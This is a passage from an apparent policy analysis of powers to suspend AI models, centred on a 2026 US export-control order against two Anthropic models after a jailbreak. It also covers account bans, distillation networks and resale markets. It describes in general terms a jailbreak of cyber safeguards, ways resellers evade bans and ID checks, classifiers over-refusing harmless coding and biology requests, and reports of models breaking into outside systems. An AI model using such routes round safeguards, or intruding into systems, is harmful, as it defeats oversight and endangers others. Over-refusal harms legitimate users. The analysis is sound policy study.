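| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Trahan) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | The Commerce Secretary | Block a release, or order an emergency halt | Discussion draft |
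| AI Kill Switch Act (Reps. Lieu and Moran) | The Homeland Security Department, consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence | Order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Not law |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it with Trahan in July, and the think tank Foundation for American Innovation noted that it included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that developers would still decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat, and that the bill would override state laws at once, though the private auditing market meant to replace them would take years to develop. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

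The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model without results from the testing system meant to show whether it is dangerous. That system would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally. The other two Commerce Department bills rely on independent verification organisations instead.

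*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, limits the emergency power to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It promises civil penalties for violations and due process for developers, but does not describe how a developer would contest a halt.

None of this is close to taking effect. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

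### People who already hold the files

The powers described so far apply only to whoever runs a service or a download page, so they cannot be used to suspend a copy on a private machine.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds a product on downloaded weights has duties of its own. If a national authority finds the product risky and in breach, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The deadline is usually no more than 15 working days. But the authority has to find each company and deal with it separately, and someone who runs a model at home for private purposes does not have these duties.

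The Commission's power also doesn't reach most makers of derivatives. Its July 2025 guidelines indicate that a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few people outside large companies could afford that much, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

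A government could go further and make it a crime to possess a particular model, as many do with images of child abuse. It would still have to find the people who hold copies, and anyone can download an ungated model without an account and then pass the file on without using a hub. The law would not reach holders in other countries unless their own governments passed the same one.

Only powers that apply before release can fully control an open-weight model. If a regulator refuses approval under a scheme like the MONITOR Act's, the weights stay with the developer. An emergency halt a week after publication would close the developer's page, but copies already downloaded would remain in circulation.

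The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. A company can do this with a model it hosts but not with one whose weights it has published. Congress would therefore have to exempt open-weight models or accept that the requirement effectively bans publishing the weights of the most advanced ones.

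## Switching off a hosted model for everyone

When the US Commerce Department acted against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, both models ran only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. One order to Anthropic was therefore enough to cut off every user. The table gives the main dates, in Eastern time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
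| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and tell it to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
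| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public, 19 days after the order |

### Amazon's report and the 90-minute deadline

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also resells its models. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading lab's models.

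Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic had also told officials that it would give about 50 more organisations its earlier Mythos model, beyond the 111 the government had approved. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

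Many accounts say that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes, a figure that comes from the company's side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) attributes it to an Anthropic source, who described a call at 1 pm on 12 June that cited a national security threat and gave no details. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also attributes the figure to a source familiar with Anthropic. Officials describe a longer exchange. One told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Politico's reporting, retold in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, puts the effort at around 24 hours. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw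 the model, and that Amodei refused.

The documents do not show who is right. Anthropic mentions no 90-minute deadline in its public statements, only an order that took effect immediately. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, describes a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" but no such deadline. If there was a 90-minute deadline, it was part of a request made by phone and expired almost three hours before the order came. The order allowed no time for compliance, and Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours to carry it out.

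### How the switch-off spread

Anthropic could close its own API and apps directly. All other access to Fable 5 went through companies that sold it or had built it into their products, and each of them had to make changes too.

| Where people used Fable 5 | What the company did | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API and apps | Disabled both models | Other Claude models still worked |
| AWS Bedrock | Revoked access in every region, at Anthropic's request | A notice that other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still worked |
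| Vercel's AI Gateway | Suspended the model for all users | A notice with no return date |
| GitHub Copilot | Suspended the model in every Copilot product | An apology and a list of Claude models that still worked |
| GitLab Duo | Left the model on the menu at first, then removed it | Errors, until they chose another model by hand |

A gateway such as Vercel's forwards requests from customers' software to models from many developers. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" Fable 5 would return. GitHub (2026) had launched the model three days earlier in its programming assistant, Copilot, across some ten products, from code editors to phone apps. Its business customers were partly shielded because their administrators had to turn Fable 5 on before anyone could use it.

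The suspension caused more disruption where a product kept offering the model after Anthropic had shut off access. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident record for the assistant on its programming platform, shows that people who selected Fable 5 got an error message and that error rates stayed high until engineers released a version without the model. GitLab did not automatically move those users to another model.

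Some customers may not have known that they depended on Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their software for aliases, which are names that point to whichever model is current, and for rules that automatically send work to a model. It also warned that a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stopped it. Switching to another model could require a separate check, since a company may have promised its customers to test models or handle their data in a certain way.

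### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, but it did not ban Fable 5 in the United States. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as sending it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Citizens and lawful permanent residents could still use the models, but a French engineer working in Texas and Anthropic's foreign staff could not.

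Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address gives only a rough location, so it could not have distinguished the French engineer from an American colleague in the same office. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to check documents for every account, so Anthropic disabled the models for everyone.

Even for Mythos 5, which only a small group of known partners could use, knowing which organisation a user belonged to did not help much, because companies employ foreign nationals. In its 26 June letter restoring some partners' access, the department also had to exempt their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

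The effect on Americans may have been deliberate. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Lutnick after reading the letter and realising it meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the nationality rule mattered because it brought the order under export law, and nobody expected Anthropic to sort its users by nationality.

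### The legal basis

The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
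- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Accounts of the legal basis conflict because the first commentators had not seen the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) described the power to stop exports that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has used this power in similar letters about chips. Reuters saw a copy of the letter on 15 June, and Bloomberg published it the next day.

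It is doubtful that either power covers a hosted model. The deemed-export rule applies to a release of technology, and Fable 5's users never see its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the department's website, and that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. That suggests the department does not already have this power.

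The department could argue that access eventually gives the technology away, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds little support for this argument in the deemed-export rule, which exempts compiled programs even though engineers can, with much labour, recover the source code from them.

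The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch them.

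The weights themselves fit export law best, but a control on weights would have affected only the few foreign employees at Anthropic who handle them. Rozenshtein notes that those employees might include researchers the company needed to fix the fault.

The second power also has a geographical problem because it concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries, including allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

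On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### What the jailbreak proved

The government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from Amazon's report. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said that the jailbreak consisted largely of asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

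Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws. Eight models reproduced the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and had a strong interest in the result. Outsiders gave it some support. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who found that the prompts supported defensive work, had received Amazon's report from Anthropic. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government has published no competing test. At a House hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's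 own evaluation of the risks. He did not describe the evaluation's findings.

The comparison with weaker models shows that this jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, but officials were also worried about the underlying model. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of that model, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If one filter had failed, another might fail to block something worse. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no such threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos, which explains why the government treated the models differently despite equal results on Amazon's test.

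Anthropic replies to that worry that it designed its safeguards to fail in small ways. It sets its classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange, to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this safety margin. Before release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic concedes that somebody will probably find one eventually. The two sides therefore disagree about how much warning a small failure gives of a large one, and a demonstration involving a handful of flaws cannot settle the question.

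Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

### Objections to the process, and the case for the power

Four House members from both parties, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, put the procedural objections to Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked when the government had first told Anthropic of its concern, whether it had given the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and whether it had tested every developer's models against the same standard. They also asked what would persuade the department to restore access and who would decide. Lutnick's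 letter had not given Anthropic details of the government's concern, and the evidence the company had received by the evening of 12 June was verbal.

The members also cited a section of the 2018 Act that requires the government to consult across departments and notify the public before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler answered at the July hearing that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process as a licence. This makes the letters quick to issue, but it also lets one department act alone and in private against one company.

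Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government about their models. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order was in practice a licensing system, because no company would now defy the White House. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release.

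The case for the government having this power does not depend on whether officials used it well in June. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer's account of both sides, describes a fast and sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, in which the government stops the exports first and settles the technical argument later. Congressman Lieu, who signed the June letter, made a related case in August in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), after OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside systems.

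Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that such a power should rest on third-party assessments and include protection against political favouritism, neither of which was in place on 12 June.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises a different objection, that export controls are the wrong tool for software because they work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of goods with serial numbers. This argument is good for model weights but weaker for hosted models, because the order closed two of those within hours.

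### The terms of return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington the weekend after the order. They wanted to show that the problem was already solved, according to the US official quoted by Axios, but CAISI and the National Security Agency, which were testing the changes, judged them inadequate and asked for more. The agency heads then gave their approval one after another.

Access to Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, stayed off for another five days. This order makes sense if the government was concerned about who might use the models, since it could check a hundred organisations but not the public.

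Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own API and apps on 1 July. Vercel announced the model's return the same day, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock that day too.

The model was the same, but Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and the classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure covers only this known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one.

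Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but gave no figure. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. According to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a guide for developers, Opus 4.8 was already answering flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology at the launch in June, and Anthropic counted such requests in under 5 per cent of sessions. After the return, Opus 4.8 handled more of the requests.

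Software that uses the API may not switch to another model automatically. According to AWS's guide to the model, Bedrock returns a success code for a blocked request and marks the refusal in a separate field, so a program that checks only for error codes could mistake a refusal for a normal reply. AWS does not charge for a request that the classifier stops at the start, but it does charge for text the model produced before a block. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advised Vercel's customers to list substitute models, which the gateway tries in order.

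In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find every flaw in Amazon's report. A request that the new classifier stops may therefore fall back to a model that can do the same job, unless that model's own safeguards block it. Blocking the technique protects against something more dangerous that Fable 5 might do, but it does little to stop people from getting the known result.

Anthropic also promised that before it releases models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government officials access to the models and their safeguards, and its staff will work alongside the testers. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks to the government, share the fixes for independent testing, and set aside computing power for government research.

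### Where users went

No published figures track the people who lost access to Fable 5. The closest source is *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website that uses data from OpenRouter, a gateway that gives developers access to several hundred models. It counts tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure text. The fourth column below is the second multiplied by the third.

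| Week | All tokens (trillions) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens (trillions) | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 June | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in the week after the order, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. According to the article, GLM models took most of the share that Anthropic lost.

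The numbers do not support so strong a claim. Anthropic's share fell by three percentage points from its peak, but total traffic was growing. Anthropic's models handled about a fifth more text in the last week of June than in the week before Fable 5 came out, and only about 5 per cent less than in the week of the release. This fits with most customers having gone back to Opus 4.8 or another Claude model, which they could do without opening a new account.

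GLM's starting share of zero is also wrong. The article's daily figures show GLM-5.1, the older model, at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2 per cent of the total, and the weekly shares appear to count only GLM-5.2. GLM's share rose to around 7 per cent by the end of the month, but a cheap new model would have attracted users anyway. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) dates the surge in Chinese open models on the gateway to March and attributes it largely to price.

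OpenRouter is also an unusual sample. OpenAI had under 5 per cent of its traffic that month, far below OpenAI's share of the wider market, and OpenRouter's customers are developers who can change models by editing a line of code. Someone using Fable 5 in Anthropic's own app would not appear in the data.

These figures are not enough to calculate displacement, because the article gives no total for Fable 5's traffic. The model had also been available for only about three days. The article cites the research firm Forrester, which expected Anthropic's direct losses to be limited because few large companies had had time to build Fable 5 into their work.

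## Cutting off a class of accounts

The June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not quickly identify them, so it cut off everyone. A provider that can tell its customers apart can block some of them from a hosted model while still serving the rest. How well this works depends on the evidence the provider uses to sort accounts and how soon the people it blocks return under other names.

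### Five tests and the evidence they need

| Test | Evidence the provider needs | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address, phone number, payment card and billing address | Who is behind a request that arrives through another country |
| Ownership | Company registers and shareholder records | Owners behind a chain of holding companies |
| Nationality | A passport or national identity card from every user | Little, but a company would have to supply one for each employee |
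| Verified identity | A government photo ID and a live selfie; for a company, a registration number as well | What the person will do with the model |
| Declared use | A description of the work, with certificates or sample reports | Whether the applicant keeps to it |

Providers use location and ownership mostly to keep people out, so they have to find the banned users among millions of others. They use verified identity and declared use mostly to let people in, so applicants have to supply the evidence, and an unchecked account gets no access.

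### OpenAI's block on China

In 2024 China was not on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but the company had enforced it lightly, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, which cites the Chinese newspaper Securities Times. In late June OpenAI warned developers in China that it would start blocking their API access on 9 July. Bloomberg could not establish what prompted the move (*OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China*, 2024).

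OpenAI applied the block according to where requests seemed to come from. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning but could not tell which of several projects had caused it. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support staff said the requests came from China or Hong Kong. A small program running on the servers of Cloudflare, a network company, had apparently triggered the warning. The program carried about 5 per cent of the developer's traffic. A customer can therefore fall into a banned class because of the location of its users or its supplier's machines.

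Two weeks before the block began, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) posted notices urging developers who were about to lose access to switch to their services. Developers who accepted count as displaced, and a US official who wanted to slow Chinese AI companies would see their move to Chinese rivals as a drawback of the block. Bloomberg also noted that many developers in China were already reaching OpenAI's tools indirectly. A filter for Chinese traffic would miss any of their requests that appeared to come from elsewhere.

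### Anthropic's rule on ownership

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but until September 2025 a Chinese company could use it through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations whose ownership makes them subject to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

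Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary abroad might serve the military. It also feared that these companies would use distillation to improve their own models. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), this was the first time a major US AI company had publicly barred customers because of their ownership, and it could affect hundreds of millions in revenue.

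Indirect ownership leaves some cases unclear. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore firm, which owns 60 per cent of a London start-up. Multiplying the two stakes gives 36 per cent, which would leave the start-up outside the rule. Tracing control up the chain would bring it under the rule, because each company owns a majority of the next. Anthropic's emphasis on control favours this stricter reading, but its announcement does not specify how to count indirect stakes. Under either method, Anthropic would need shareholder records for two companies, and those records would not reveal an employee's personal account.

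### Identity checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for proof of identity in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that the company meant to do this only in a "small number of cases", such as when users access certain capabilities or during routine platform checks.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the procedure. The user needs a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them, for instance to review an appeal. A driving licence is enough, so a user can pass without proving nationality.

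OpenAI has extra requirements for individuals who want its models' full help with security work. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they must pass an ID and background check, and OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of their device. They must then sign in with a physical security key. The ID check ties the account to a real person and the key makes the account harder to steal, but neither shows whether that person will misuse the model.

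Existing members originally had until 1 September 2026 to get a key. OpenAI's help pages now give the deadline as 1 October, which suggests that even vetted users needed extra time.

### Accounts that come back

Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that, despite its regional ban, three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

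The total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual. Anthropic said that the campaigns were recognizable by their repetition, with very similar prompts arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. A provider that judges each account separately would probably miss this pattern.

Many of the accounts came from services that resell access to US models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An effective regional ban should at least delay access to a new model, and here the delay was a day or less.

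All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and used the report to argue for the export controls on chips that it has long supported. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Outsiders cannot check the attributions without the logs.

A little arithmetic explains why banning accounts one by one barely dents such a network. The share of its accounts that work at any moment is

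average life of an account ÷ (average life + time to replace it).

Suppose the provider bans each account after 20 days, and the network needs six hours to replace it. At any given time, about 99 per cent of the network's accounts work (20 ÷ 20.25). If the provider bans each account after two days instead, 89 per cent still work. To halve the network's capacity, it would have to ban every account within six hours of its first use. These numbers are invented, but Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found in a study of the resale market that suppliers can replace a banned account within hours.

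Faster bans still raise the network's costs because it has to obtain more accounts. A provider can disrupt the network more by finding what the accounts have in common, such as a shared payment method, and banning them together. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated accounts and now shares technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies.

### The resale market

Qian thinks that Anthropic, and the White House in an April 2026 memo making similar accusations, misread what they found. In her account, the Chinese developers accused of distillation are a handful of customers in a much larger market that also serves students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. She draws on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations. Willison (2026), a programmer who summarised a separate investigation by Matt Lenhard, describes a similar mix of buyers, who want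 cheap access or a way round regional limits and in some cases are collecting data for distillation.

These descriptions are compatible with Anthropic's, since the network it described also mixed in unrelated customers. Closing 20,000 resale accounts may therefore shut out a rival's training project along with thousands of people who were writing software or essays. All of these users are breaking Anthropic's rules, but they pose very different risks.

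Qian found that resellers usually charge about one yuan for a dollar's worth of use, and estimates that their prices are 70 to 90 per cent below the official ones. This suggests that bans are not making accounts scarce, since scarcity should push the price of resold access above the official price. Resellers' other ways of making money weaken that evidence, however. Some sell a cheaper model under the name of an expensive one. Chinese developers also say that resellers sell the logs of their customers' requests as training data, but Qian could not verify how common that is.

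Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, whose work Qian cites, audited 17 of these services and found widespread model swapping. On a medical test, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent, compared with almost 84 per cent for Google's official version. Some people who think they have got round a ban are therefore using another model, perhaps an open-weight one that no ban covers. Counting their purchases would overstate how much of the cut-off use returned to the banned model.

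Identity checks have not closed the market either. Qian describes a series of measures, from location blocks to requirements for phone numbers, foreign payment cards and live selfies, and says that each has led people to sell ways around it. Some of these sellers exploit people in poorer countries, who may face legal trouble when others use their identities.

Her larger worry is that a terrorist could use the same route as a student. The provider sees the reseller's account and address but not the person asking. A safety plan that relies on banning dangerous users assumes that each account belongs to one identifiable customer, which is not true when access is resold.

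### How many bans are right

Suppose a provider with a million accounts wants to ban the 0.5 per cent, or 5,000, that belong to fraudsters. Its detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented. The provider bans

- 5,000 × 0.90 = 4,500 fraudsters, and
- 995,000 × 0.01 = 9,950 other customers.

Of the 14,450 bans, 4,500 are right, or 31 per cent. The detector makes few mistakes about any one customer, but honest customers outnumber fraudsters by 199 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more bans than the fraudsters do. In general,

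share of bans that are right = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of accounts that are targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Targets banned | Others banned | Share of bans that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 5,000 | 9,950 | 33% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |
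| Targets make up 5% of accounts | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| Flagged accounts may pass an ID check before any ban | 2,250 | 498 | 82% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes most bans correct, while catching every target barely raises the proportion of correct bans. A provider can also start with a group where targets are common, such as accounts that share one suspicious payment method.

The last row assumes that 95 per cent of the honest customers pass the ID check and that half the fraudsters pass using bought identities. The check spares more than 9,000 customers, but the provider then catches only 45 per cent of its targets. That is probably a good trade if the flagged accounts are sending spam. If a few of them may be preparing an attack, the provider might suspend all the flagged accounts first and restore access to customers who pass the ID check.

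Real figures are less informative than the example. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. For the previous half-year, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, and No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful account bans, quotes the company's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successes.

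| Period | Bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold, people appealed at the same rate, and an appeal became about three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The 42,000 successful appeals are best read as a minimum for wrongful bans, because many people never appeal, and a reseller who loses a thousand accounts has little reason to. The totals also combine every reason Anthropic lists for a ban, including violating its usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported location, so they don't show how often any one test flags accounts wrongly.

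### Restricted tiers

A provider can avoid most false alarms by keeping strict safeguards by default and relaxing them only for customers who prove that they need more access. Most tiers with relaxed safeguards are for cybersecurity work.

In April 2026 Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI planned to open its cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had passed verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI says its programme, now called Daybreak, has since grown to thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations. Anthropic also promised, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, to open Mythos-class models to a wider group of vetted defenders, and these models are now part of its general programme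 for security work.

That programme has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the terms:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploit code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
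| Specialized | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government helps review each case |

Riskier tiers require more evidence from applicants. Applicants for the Defense tier verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they use basic account security. A testing firm that wants the Red Team tier also needs a recognised proof of competence, such as an accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. All tiers forbid some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

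OpenAI also varies access by model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* introduced two tiers in August, Blue for most defenders and Red for approved organisations that do more sensitive work. OpenAI now relaxes GPT-6 Sol's safeguards for both tiers, but only Red users get fewer refusals from the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires further approval.

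Vetting an organisation does not guarantee control over who uses the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Resale could also give outsiders access, so OpenAI bans members from reselling their access or building it into products for customers. Anthropic allows some services for customers, but only with separate approval.

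### Closing or narrowing a tier

When a provider closes a restricted tier, members usually keep their accounts and go back to the general version with its ordinary safeguards. They lose more if the tier is the only way to reach a model, as it is for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Only the members notice the closure, and they had shown that they needed the extra help.

A provider can also shrink a tier without closing it. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require Defense members to use phishing-resistant sign-in and will stop accepting long-lived API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the user limit for the Red Team or Specialized tier, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic also reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that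 breaks its policies.

OpenAI has already removed Blue tier access from a small number of individual members because of a fault in its own verification process. It apologised to these members, who had done nothing wrong, but left them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. Support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

Narrowing a tier can be quick. When a customer changes which of its projects may use Daybreak, the change reaches the API within about 15 minutes. OpenAI does not say how long its own withdrawals take, but they apply to a list of known accounts, so they should not need the hours that Anthropic took to withdraw Fable 5 everywhere.

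### Hugging Face's refused requests

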